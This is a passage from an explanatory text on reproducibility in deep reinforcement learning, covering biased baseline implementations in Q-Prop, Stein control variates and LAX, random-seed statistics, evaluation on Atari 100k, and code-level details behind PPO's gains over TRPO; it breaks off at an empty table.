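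Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues had deliberately proposed a mixture of this kind in *Interpolated Policy Gradient* (2017). Their method, IPG, multiplies the learning-signal term by $1-\nu$, where the researcher chooses $\nu$, and leaves the gradient of the critic (the learned approximation of $Q$) at full weight. At $\nu=0$ the method is Q-Prop, and at $\nu=1$ it follows the critic alone. They proved bounds on the bias that depend on the critic's worst error and how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. In their experiments, a mixture usually did better than either extreme.

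The IPG code contained the same one-sided division, so the weight on the learning signal was $(1-\nu)/\sigma$ instead of $1-\nu$. With $\nu=0.2$ and $\sigma=10$, the weight was 0.08, as if $\nu$ had been 0.92. Even $\nu=0$, the supposedly unbiased setting, gave a mixture. Because $\sigma$ changes as the agent learns, the mixture also changed unintentionally during training.

To test how much this mattered, Tucker and colleagues ran three programs with 10 random seeds each: the conservative version of Q-Prop as released, the same code with the correction also divided by $\hat\sigma$, and TRPO. They kept the default settings and collected 5,000 steps for each update. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the corrected Q-Prop performed about as well as TRPO, and the released version beat both. On CartPole, a simple balancing task with discrete actions, all three performed almost the same.

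The improvement over TRPO on the two robots was real, and anyone could reproduce it with the published code. But it came from the bias, whereas Gu and colleagues had attributed it to a method that reduces variance "without adding bias". A researcher who implemented Q-Prop from the formulas alone would have got roughly the same performance as TRPO.

Some of the original evidence fits the new explanation just as well. Gu and colleagues found that Q-Prop could learn HalfCheetah from a single episode per update, whereas TRPO typically needed about 25, and they took this as a sign of much lower variance. But a program that shrinks the noisiest term in its gradient estimate would also work with small batches.

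Their results for DDPG, an older method that follows the critic's gradient alone, suggest why relying on the critic can help. On HalfCheetah, DDPG crossed the return threshold of 4,700 after 600 episodes, while Q-Prop and TRPO both needed more than 20,000. On Humanoid, DDPG never got beyond an average return of 552, while TRPO reached 918 within 30,000 episodes and Q-Prop passed 3,492. The critic's gradient by itself was thus very useful on HalfCheetah but nearly useless on Humanoid, while the released Q-Prop, which combined it with sampled returns, did well on both.

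### Stein control variates: a badly fitted value function

The largest claimed reductions in variance, up to six orders of magnitude, came from the Stein control variates. To measure them, Liu and colleagues held a Walker2d policy fixed and fitted the baseline functions on a large, separate set of samples, so the functions could not overfit the data used to measure the variance. But there was a problem with the estimator they compared against.

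That estimator used GAE with a learned value function $\hat V$ and no additional baseline. This is normal practice because GAE already subtracts $\hat V(s)$. If $\hat V$ is accurate, the advantage estimates average zero in every state, so a state-only baseline has nothing left to remove. Errors in $\hat V$ leave an offset in each state, which adds variance.

In a second invented example, which gives a sense of the scale, two equally likely actions in some state have expected returns of 1,001 and 999, and later events add noise to the return with a standard deviation of 1. The factors $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ are +0.5 and −0.5. The value function should output 1,000, but after too little training it still outputs 0, so with $\lambda=1$ in GAE the advantage estimate equals the return.

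| Additional baseline function | Variance of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 250,000.25 |
| Best state-only function (1,000) | 0.25 |
| Best action-dependent function (1,001 and 999) | 0.25 |

Both the action-dependent function and a constant cut the variance by a factor of a million. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly credit action dependence with the entire reduction.

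With smaller values of $\lambda$, GAE passes on only part of the error. If $\hat V$ is too low by the same amount $e$ in every state, each one-step error $\delta_t$ is too high by $(1-\gamma)e$. Far from the end of an episode, the advantage estimate is then too high by

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,e.$$

Liu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ and $\lambda=0.98$, which makes the fraction about one fifth. Subtracting the batch average removes only the offset that all states share, so errors that vary from state to state remain.

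The Stein functions had the form $b(s,a)=\hat V(s)+\psi(s,a)$, which made it easy for them to correct such errors. The researchers fitted $\hat V$ first and $\psi$ separately, intending $\psi$ to capture differences between actions. But $\psi$ also took the state as an input, so it could learn whatever $\hat V$ had missed about the state.

Tucker and colleagues checked this by adding a state-only function to the released code. It gave about as low a variance as the action-dependent function, whether they fitted the functions to the observed returns or to minimize variance. The large gap between the plain value function and everything else came from the poor fit of $\hat V$, which can happen, for instance, when a program takes too few gradient steps on the value function before using it.

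### Fitting the function on the batch it corrects

The Stein code had another fault, which affected training. In each round it collected a batch of data, fitted the baseline function to that batch, and used it to compute the policy gradient from the same batch. The proof that a baseline function adds no bias assumes the function is fixed before the agent samples its actions. A function fitted to the same batch depends on those actions and their returns, so the proof does not apply.

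The extreme case is easiest to follow with a state-only function. In the earlier example, two equally likely actions have returns of 101 and 99 and factors of +0.5 and −0.5, and the correct gradient is 0.5. If the agent visits the state once and the program then sets $b(s)$ to the return it has just observed, the learning signal is either 101 − 101 or 99 − 99. Both are zero, so the gradient estimate has no variance and the agent learns nothing.

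Partial fitting causes a smaller version of the same error. If $b(s)$ starts at the correct value of 100 and moves a fraction $k$ of the way toward the observed return, the learning signal is multiplied by $1-k$. With $k=0.2$, the average gradient is 0.4 instead of 0.5, but its direction is unchanged. A real network fits some states more closely than others, so it shrinks their contributions by different amounts, which can also change the gradient's direction.

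An action-dependent network that fits every sampled return exactly also reduces the learning signal to zero, but the correction term remains. For continuous actions, that term depends on the slope of the baseline $b$ with respect to the action. The batch determines the value of $b$ at each sampled action but barely constrains its slope there, so the update depends on how the network interpolates between samples.

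The bias is larger when the function can fit more freely. Using a small network or stopping the fitting early limits the bias, so its size is hard to predict from the formulas.

Liu and colleagues disclosed this bias. They wrote that it is often negligible in practice and that fitting on data from the previous round avoids it. They tried that remedy on Hopper and Walker2d, using data from one or two rounds earlier, and saw no improvement over the original procedure. They suggested that they had stopped the fitting early enough to prevent overfitting.

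Tucker and colleagues tested the question on Humanoid and HalfCheetah instead. They compared five programs built on the Stein code, with five seeds each and 10,000 steps per update:

- PPO without an additional baseline function.
- The Stein method as released.
- A version of the released method that drew a fresh action to estimate the correction term.
- A version that updated the policy first and fitted the action-dependent function afterwards, which removes the bias.
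- The same unbiased procedure with a state-only function.

The released method, which was biased, performed best on Humanoid, but the biased methods were unstable on HalfCheetah. The two unbiased versions performed alike, so making the baseline depend on the action brought no benefit once the bias was removed.

The version with a fresh action gave further evidence of overfitting. After PPO's first step on a batch, the current policy differs from the one that chose the stored actions, so the released code weighted each stored action by the probability ratio $\rho$ from PPO's objective. Drawing a new action from the current policy avoids these weights and should reduce the variance, but the agent learned worse. Tucker and colleagues attributed this to the function overfitting the actions in the batch, which made it less reliable for new ones.

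Like Q-Prop's gain, the Stein method's gain on Humanoid appeared again in the rerun, but the unbiased method did not account for it. The gain is less dependable because the same fault that helped on Humanoid caused trouble on HalfCheetah. The earlier check on Hopper and Walker2d could not have revealed this.

### LAX: two advantage estimators and the wrong variance

The code for LAX's experiments with continuous actions computed the advantage differently for LAX and for A2C, the method LAX was supposed to improve on. A difference in learning speed could therefore have come from the action-dependent function, the advantage estimator, or both.

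The code also recorded the variance of a gradient estimator that neither LAX nor A2C used, so its variance curves could not support the claim that LAX made the gradient less noisy.

Grathwohl and colleagues corrected the advantage estimator in their public code. Tucker and colleagues modified the corrected version to record the variance of the gradients the programs actually used, then ran the inverted pendulum task with five seeds. LAX did no better than the state-only function.

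These faults affected only the continuous-control experiments. The paper's results on Cart-pole, Lunar Lander and image models came from separate code. Grathwohl and colleagues disclosed a smaller issue in the Cart-pole and Lunar Lander experiments, where they had used a slightly biased procedure to draw one of the random quantities that RELAX needs. They did not report how much this changed the results.

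Grathwohl and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on October 31, 2017, and the third on February 23, 2018. In the third version, they thank George Tucker for finding a bug and state that the published results come from the corrected code. They still report that LAX solved the inverted pendulum task about three times as fast as A2C.

This conflicts with the rerun, even though both groups used the same task, five seeds and batches of 2,500 steps. The choice of settings may explain the difference. Grathwohl and colleagues argued that lower variance lets LAX use larger learning rates, so a rerun with other settings could miss an advantage that appears only after tuning. Their larger search for LAX could also have exaggerated any advantage. Neither paper settles the matter, so the LAX result on this task remains disputed.

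### A value function that accounts for the time left

The variance measurements had suggested that improving the value function would help more than adding action dependence. Tucker and colleagues found a specific weakness in how the value network handles time. The benchmark robots run for at most 1,000 steps, but the network usually receives only the state of the body as input, so it has to predict the same return for the same state whether 900 steps remain or 10.

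Suppose a robot stands still and earns a reward of 1 per step, with $\gamma=0.99$. With 1,000 rewards left, the discounted return is almost exactly 100. With 100 left it is 63.4, and with 10 left it is 9.6. If the robot's body looks the same throughout, the network can predict only one value. The prediction with the smallest average squared error over the episode is about 90, which is 10 too low at the start and 80 too high when 10 rewards remain.

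Their horizon-aware value function gives the network two outputs, $\hat r(s)$ and $\hat V'(s)$, and combines them with the time left:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\Big)\hat r(s_t)+\hat V'(s_t),$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode. One can think of $\hat r(s)$ as the average reward per step from this state onward and of $\hat V'(s)$ as an adjustment for the particular state. The sum in parentheses is known exactly and shrinks as the episode runs out. For the robot that stands still, $\hat r=1$ and $\hat V'=0$ give the correct value at every step.

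The change is small. Both outputs share the hidden layers of one network, which the program trains on observed returns as before. The value function still depends only on the state and the time, so improving it does not require a correction term. The design does assume that the time limit is part of the task and not just a way to cut training into manageable pieces.

Tucker and colleagues added the new horizon-aware value function to a well-tuned public TRPO implementation. They compared this version with plain TRPO and with two versions that had an additional baseline, one state-only and one action-dependent. They ran all four on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, with five seeds each. The horizon-aware version did best in all three environments, while the version with the unbiased action-dependent baseline again failed to beat plain TRPO.

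This last result strengthens the case against action dependence on these tasks because it does not rely on the Q-Prop or Stein code. When the researchers removed the bias from each codebase, the advantage disappeared.

Other researchers had already used a simpler way to tell the network about time, supplying the time left as an extra input. In a separate comparison with 25,000 steps per update, the horizon-aware version also compared favorably with this alternative. The group that proposed the method ran these comparisons, and used only five seeds per program. Still, the improvement comes from correcting a known error in the old value function, and it appeared on every robot they tried.

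### Who found the faults, and how the original authors responded

The audit was partly a self-correction, since four of Q-Prop's five authors co-wrote it and now explained the method's gains differently. They were Shixiang Gu (first author of both Q-Prop and IPG), Zoubin Ghahramani, Richard Turner and Sergey Levine. Hao Liu and Qiang Liu, who had worked on the Stein control variates, helped the auditors understand their code, and Cathy Wu, first author of the paper on factorized functions, took part in discussions.

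The later version of the Stein paper includes the disclosure about fitting and the test on earlier batches. However, Liu and colleagues still attribute the low variance on Walker2d to their more flexible functions, without the state-only comparison that Tucker and colleagues added. Someone who read only that paper would draw the wrong conclusion about what reduced the variance.

The audit found no error in the mathematics of the estimators. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* derives the same kind of action-dependent function and correctly describes the resulting gradient as unbiased. This is true when the function is chosen independently of the batch and the program scales both terms alike. The released Stein code violated the first condition, and the Q-Prop code violated the second.

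Readers could not have learned any of this from the papers alone. The Q-Prop pseudocode omits the division by $\hat\sigma$, and the LAX paper does not indicate that its two methods estimated advantages differently. Tucker and colleagues wrote that they could not have done the work without the released code, and they published their own so that others could reproduce their results. They could not examine the code for Wu and colleagues' factorized functions, and they did not determine what had caused the gains on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant.

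## Random seeds: differences that appear by chance

Several of the comparisons of action-dependent baselines used five or fewer random seeds per program, and the audit that corrected them mostly used five. Two averages over so few runs can differ widely even when both come from the same program.

### Ten runs of one program

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked like results from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups differ only by chance.

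Both numbers are averages over the whole training curve, so they are hard to interpret. In a single test on two groups of five, a t of −9.09 would give a p-value below 0.0001. Testing along the curve adds less evidence than it seems to, because a run that gets ahead early often stays ahead.

There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and nearly always some of them show an impressive difference between the groups. If the ten final scores are 1 through 10, for example, putting the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other gives t = 5 and p = 0.001. Henderson and colleagues split their runs at random, so they did not pick such a case on purpose. Their single split proves that averages over five runs can be badly misleading, but finding out how often this happens takes many splits.

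In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer measured how often statistical tests find a false difference between groups of DDPG runs. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 HalfCheetah runs with the same settings and tested for a difference. A test with a 5% threshold should find a false difference 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different scatter, found one slightly more often than that. A test based on bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, found one about 10% of the time.

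They also gave an example of such a false alarm, in which they treated two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program from OpenAI Baselines as different algorithms. Each run in a set used a different seed. The two sets differed on HalfCheetah with p = 0.031, and the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

The risk of a false alarm grows when a paper tests several tasks. With a 5% false-alarm rate per task and ten independent tasks, two identical programs have a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant difference on at least one.

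### Reporting only the best runs

According to a survey of published work by Henderson and colleagues, the paper that introduced ACKTR, a policy-gradient method, reported only the top two or three runs, and a 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues on asynchronous training reported the top five.

Selecting the best runs always pushes the score up, whereas ordinary chance variation can move it either way. The error grows with the number of runs to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve, the best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best three of fifty average about 1.9.

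Selection also favors erratic methods, as in this invented example:

| Method | True average | Standard deviation | Expected average of the best 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3,500 | 200 | 3,713 |
| Erratic | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,065 |

The steady method is 500 points better, but it appears about 350 points worse in the selected scores. If researchers select runs only for their own method, they can report a gain even over an identical program. For the erratic program in the table, that gain would average 1,065 points.

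### How many seeds a comparison needs

A test can also fail to detect a real difference. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Power rises with the size of the difference and the number of runs. It falls when results vary more between runs or the significance threshold is stricter.

Henderson and colleagues' comparison of ACKTR and DDPG on Walker2d had low statistical power, with five runs of each method. ACKTR averaged 2,285 and DDPG 1,582, a lead of 44%, but the p-value was 0.334 and the 95% interval for the lead ran from −81% to 112%. These results are consistent with ACKTR being much better, much worse or about the same.

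As a worked example, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to its actions, the other by adding noise to the network's parameters. In a pilot study with five seeds each, their average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The gap of 1,382 points was not significant in Welch's test (p = 0.1). Colas and colleagues then asked how often the test would miss a true difference of this size.

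With $N$ runs of each method, the standard error of the gap, meaning its typical chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1341^2+990^2}{N}}.$$

With five runs, the standard error of the difference is about 745 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of about 1.88 standard errors, or 1,400 points. A true difference of 1,382 is slightly smaller than that, so the test misses it about 51% of the time. With ten runs, the standard error falls to 527 and the required gap to about 920, and the test misses the difference only 19% of the time. Researchers often aim for a miss rate of 20%, so ten seeds would be enough.

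Colas and colleagues then ran ten seeds of each version. The averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was now statistically significant (p = 0.0037).

A one-sided test checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test, which allows for either method to be better, would need about 13 seeds by the same calculation.

The example also shows how small experiments exaggerate real gains. With five seeds, only observed differences above about 1,400 points count as significant. If the true difference is 1,382, every significant result overstates it. A field that mostly publishes significant results from small experiments will report inflated gains, even if everyone runs the tests honestly.

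The number of seeds needed to detect a difference between two methods rises steeply as the difference shrinks. The next table assumes bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1,000 for both methods, a two-sided test at the 5% level and a 20% chance of missing a real difference.

| True difference | Seeds needed for each method |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 500 | 64 |
| 250 | 253 |

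Halving the difference between two programs roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed to detect it. In the earlier example of a gain split into four parts, the new idea itself added 50 points. If each program's scores had a standard deviation of 500 across runs, detecting those 50 points would take more than 1,500 seeds per program.

Calculating how many seeds an experiment needs requires an estimate of the standard deviation across runs, which a small pilot study tends to underestimate. In a simulated case, Colas and colleagues tried to detect a difference of 0.9 between methods whose true standard deviation was 1, which required 17 seeds. A pilot study with five runs could easily give an estimate of 0.6, and the calculated number of seeds would then be only seven. They advised using at least 20 runs in the pilot study and more seeds in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

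### How widely runs really vary

The standard formulas also assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) checked this in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training PPO and SAC, another widely used method for continuous control, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over all of training. In about two thirds of the cases, the scores did not follow a bell curve, according to a statistical test. Some distributions had a long tail on one side, and others had two peaks.

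On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero, while the rest did much better. A researcher who runs five seeds there has a 17% chance of seeing no failures, which would make PPO look reliable, and a 16% chance of seeing three or more, which would make it look as if PPO usually fails.

The usual error bars can hide how much individual runs vary. A standard error or confidence interval shows how precisely we know the average, and it shrinks as more runs are added. With 100 runs, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, but individual runs vary as much as before. Someone who plans to train a single agent needs to know about that variation. Even the standard deviation can mislead. On pendulum-swingup, the failed runs fell below the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

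Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, as a percentage of the task's full scoring range. They compared four methods on 21 tasks where the better runs of every method reached a reasonable score. The average gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, and 18% and 12% for TD-MPC2 and TD-MPC, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. In the supervised-learning experiments they ran for comparison, the gap never exceeded 5%.

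A few seeds can be enough to compare two methods even when their scores vary widely from run to run. Tanaka and Mahmood ran DQN and Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements, 100 times each on each of five Atari games. Both methods' scores varied a lot, but Rainbow's 5th-percentile score averaged 49% of the scoring range, while DQN's 95th-percentile score averaged 28%. When nearly the worst runs of one method beat nearly the best runs of the other, a handful of seeds is enough to tell which is better.

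### Atari 100k

Differences between published methods are often much smaller than that. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined a benchmark where small differences decided the rankings. In Atari 100k, an agent learns each of 26 games from only 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. Researchers usually convert each game score to a human-normalized score,

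$$\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}},$$

so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. They then average the runs for each game and report the median game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game.

Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five methods 100 times on every game, or 2,600 training runs per method. They repeatedly drew a few runs from this collection to simulate what a typical paper would have reported. The medians varied so much that a fresh set of runs could easily have changed a paper's conclusion.

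The median was also biased. For SPR, one of the five methods, the typical median from five runs differed by 0.03 from the median from 100 runs. That is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a version of DrQ, another of the methods. The size and direction of the bias depended on the method, so comparing methods does not cancel it out.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that reliable comparisons of medians would take about 50 to 100 runs per game. They also compared SPR with itself after artificially raising one copy's scores. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Few research groups can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed tools that get more information from a small number of them.

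### Four tools and a small calculation

In this invented example, two methods play four games, with two runs per game. All scores are human-normalized.

| Game | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0, 6.0 | 0.9, 1.5 |

The plain mean is 1.3 for A and 0.75 for B, but A's lead comes from a single game. The median of the game averages is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The median depends on little of the data, since A's median would be the same even if all its runs on Game 1 had scored zero.

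The interquartile mean pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For A, the eight scores in order are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 2.0 and 6.0. Dropping the two lowest and two highest leaves an average of 0.525, compared with 0.75 for B. A single huge score has little effect on this measure, which still uses half of the runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that it varied less than the median and required fewer runs to detect improvements.

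A stratified bootstrap interval shows how uncertain such a number is. For each game separately, the program draws as many runs as there were originally, with repeats allowed. It then computes the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs. One draw for A might be 0.1 and 0.1 for Game 1, 0.2 and 0.4 for Game 2, 0.8 and 0.8 for Game 3, and 2.0 and 6.0 for Game 4, which gives 0.55. The program repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Here the interval is 0.43 to 0.60 for A and 0.65 to 0.85 for B.

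Drawing runs separately for each game keeps every game equally represented. Otherwise, some draws would contain too many runs of an easy game. Two runs per game are still far too few for a trustworthy interval. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found intervals reasonably accurate from about ten runs per game. Colas and colleagues had asked for at least 20 runs, but they were testing a single task, whereas ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores.

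A performance profile shows what fraction of runs score above each possible threshold $\tau$. With $M$ games and $N$ runs per game, it is

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on game $m$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Half of A's runs score above 0.5, compared with three quarters of B's. But a quarter of A's runs beat the human reference score of 1, and only one in eight of B's do. The two curves cross, so neither method is better at every threshold. A single summary number would hide this.

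The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on the same game, averaged over games. The calculation compares every run of B with every run of A and counts a tie as half a win. B wins three of the four comparisons on Game 1, all four on Game 2, three on Game 3 and none on Game 4. The average is

$$\frac{0.75+1+0.75+0}{4}=0.625.$$

This measure ignores the size of each win, so A's enormous lead on Game 4 counts no more than B's modest lead on Game 2. The interquartile mean has a similar problem, since it discards most of A's scores on its best game. If a method fails completely in a fifth of its runs, the interquartile mean could discard every failure.

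### Published rankings that changed

Two of the five methods, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow adjusted to learn from little data. OTR had the higher published median, but the 100-run experiment suggested that DER may be better. The original ranking could have been due to chance in a few runs.

CURL adds a training objective that helps the network recognize useful features of the screen. Its published median was higher than DER's, but the comparison was flawed because the two methods were scored differently. DER's score was its performance at the end of training, a common and fairly safe measure, while CURL's reported results involved taking a maximum over evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER's results were far above those reported for CURL. DER also did better when both methods were scored at the end of training.

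SUNRISE, a method that trains several networks together, used a similar rule. Much of its reported improvement over DER disappeared when both methods were scored the same way.

Taking the maximum of a run's evaluation scores inflates the result for the same reason as selecting the best runs. Suppose an agent has stopped improving and its true average score is 100, but each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten independent evaluations will average about 131. Extra seeds do not remove this bias, because it is present in every run. A confidence interval can make the problem worse by giving a precise estimate of the average maximum instead of the agent's average score.

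Later methods went well beyond these scores. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reported superhuman performance on Atari 100k.

### Repeated runs in language-model training

Training a language model by reinforcement learning takes much more computation than training an agent on 100,000 steps of an Atari game, so it is harder to repeat runs. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured the spread between repeated runs on a small scale in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve programming tasks by issuing computer commands, and rewarded it when its solution passed the tests. The main run took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs.

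The researchers compared three nearly identical runs. They took the saved models from different points in training and used a different learning rate for one run, so these were not pure repeats with different seeds. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on three benchmarks.

| Run | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
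| Main run | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| Different saved step | 35.7 | 19.3 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
| Different learning rate | 31.3 | 15.4 | 12.4 | 19.7 |

The three runs' average scores have a range of 2.0 points, but their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 have a range of almost five. The main run scores highest on that benchmark, while the second run scores highest on OpenThoughts-TBLite. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks could have reported a sizable gain for either run, depending on which benchmark it used.

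Part of this variation comes from testing. When Raoof and colleagues evaluated the main model twice, most benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks changed by about 11 points. More test tasks or repeated evaluations would make a particular model's score more precise, but more training runs would not.

Raoof and colleagues conclude that their training is reproducible to within about two points, but three runs are weak evidence for that figure. The standard deviation of the three runs' averages is about 1.1 points, though if scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 6.7. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two methods requires 17 runs per method, which would take about 37,500 GPU-hours in total.

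The measured spread still helps interpret their main comparison, which trained one model on each of eight data sources. The best source averaged 21.7% and the runner-up 17.4%. The best source's first place looks fairly secure, because even the weakest of the three near-repeats trained on it scored 19.7%. The sources ranked third to seventh scored between 15.1% and 16.2%, a range smaller than the gap between near-repeats on a single source, so their order could easily change in a rerun.

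## PPO and TRPO: gains that came from details of the code

Running more seeds can establish that one program beats another, but not which part of the program is responsible. PPO's inventors presented it as an improvement on TRPO and attributed the improvement to its clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues later trained enough agents to make chance an unlikely explanation, and found that most of PPO's lead came from small details of its code that were missing from the TRPO code.

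### The two objectives

With $\rho_t$ again the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, TRPO solves

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t\hat A_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big]\le\delta,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over a batch and $\delta$ is the cap on the KL divergence. An exact solution is out of reach, so the program replaces the objective by a linear approximation and the constraint by a quadratic one, at considerable computing cost.

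PPO drops the constraint and uses ordinary gradient steps to maximize

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with "tuned" versions of TRPO and several other methods, and PPO did better on almost all of the robot tasks. Their ablation suggested that clipping was the reason. The version with clipping had the best score, 0.82, while the version without clipping scored −0.39 and did much worse than a random policy on HalfCheetah.

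### Nine details in the PPO code

Engstrom and colleagues examined the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines and listed nine additions that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), an ICLR Blog Track post by Huang and colleagues, catalogues the same code and gives many of the exact settings.

Value clipping changes how the program trains the value network. The paper describes ordinary regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the prediction $V$ and a target $V_{\text{targ}}$. The code instead minimizes

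$$\max\Big[(V-V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ \big(\operatorname{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)-V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier prediction and $\epsilon$ has the same value as in the policy objective. Suppose the old prediction is 10, the target is 20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once $V$ passes 10.2, the second error is the larger one. It no longer depends on $V$, so this state stops contributing to the training. At 0.2 per round, the network would need about 50 rounds to reach the target. If all rewards were ten times smaller, it would need only five.

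Reward scaling removes this dependence on units. The program keeps a running discounted sum, $R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of the sums seen so far. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so the scaled rewards stay the same. The program does not subtract the mean. Doing so could change the task, since a robot that earns a constant bonus for each step on its feet would no longer gain anything by staying up. Scaling mainly affects the value network, because the program separately rescales the advantages before it updates the policy.

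The code initializes the networks' weights with orthogonal matrices, which help signals keep their size from layer to layer. It multiplies these matrices by $\sqrt2$ for hidden layers, 1 for the value output and 0.01 for the policy output. The small policy factor keeps a new policy's average action close to zero in every state, so the agent begins with random movements around a neutral position.

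Learning-rate annealing shrinks the gradient steps as training proceeds. On the robot tasks, the code lowers the learning rate linearly from 0.0003 to 0. Schulman and colleagues list a falling learning rate for their Atari experiments, but only a fixed value of 0.0003 for the main robot benchmark.

The other five details are simpler:

- Reward clipping cuts off scaled rewards outside a fixed range, such as −10 to 10.
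- Observation normalization shifts and rescales the inputs so that they have mean 0 and variance 1.
- Observation clipping cuts off the normalized inputs, usually at −10 and 10.
- The networks use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as the activation function between layers, which the paper does mention.
- Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.5.

### Sixteen configurations

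Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test four details in every combination: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing. For each of the $2^4=16$ on/off configurations, they trained agents on Humanoid and Walker2d at several learning rates, with five seeds each, and kept the learning rate with the best average. Without this retuning, a learning rate suited to the full program could have made the stripped-down versions look worse than they were.

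This left 80 agents per task. For each detail, the researchers compared the 40 agents that had it with the 40 that did not, so using five seeds per configuration was less of a weakness than it would be when comparing just two configurations. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect, and the highest scores required all three. Value clipping did not have a notable effect.

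### Four programs

To separate the effect of the code details from the effect of choosing PPO or TRPO, the main experiment compared both algorithms with and without the details. Each score is an average over at least 80 agents, followed by a 95% bootstrap interval.

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
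| PPO without them | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| Largest effect of switching algorithm | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| Largest effect of the details | 557 | 421 | 444 |

Engstrom and colleagues call the last two rows the "average algorithmic improvement" and the "average code-level improvement", but each number is the larger of two differences, not their average. (The rounded Hopper scores give 423 instead of 421.) The numbers also don't show the direction of a difference, and the 224 points on Humanoid are in TRPO's favor.

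Published comparisons of this kind measure the lead of PPO with the code details over TRPO without them. That lead can be divided between the algorithm and the details by changing one at a time, but the division depends on which changes first. On Walker2d, switching from TRPO to PPO first lowers the score by 56 points, and adding the details then raises it by 557. Adding the details first raises the score by 259 points, and switching to PPO then raises it by another 242. Averaged over the two orders, the details account for 408 points of the 501-point lead and the algorithm for 93.

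| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
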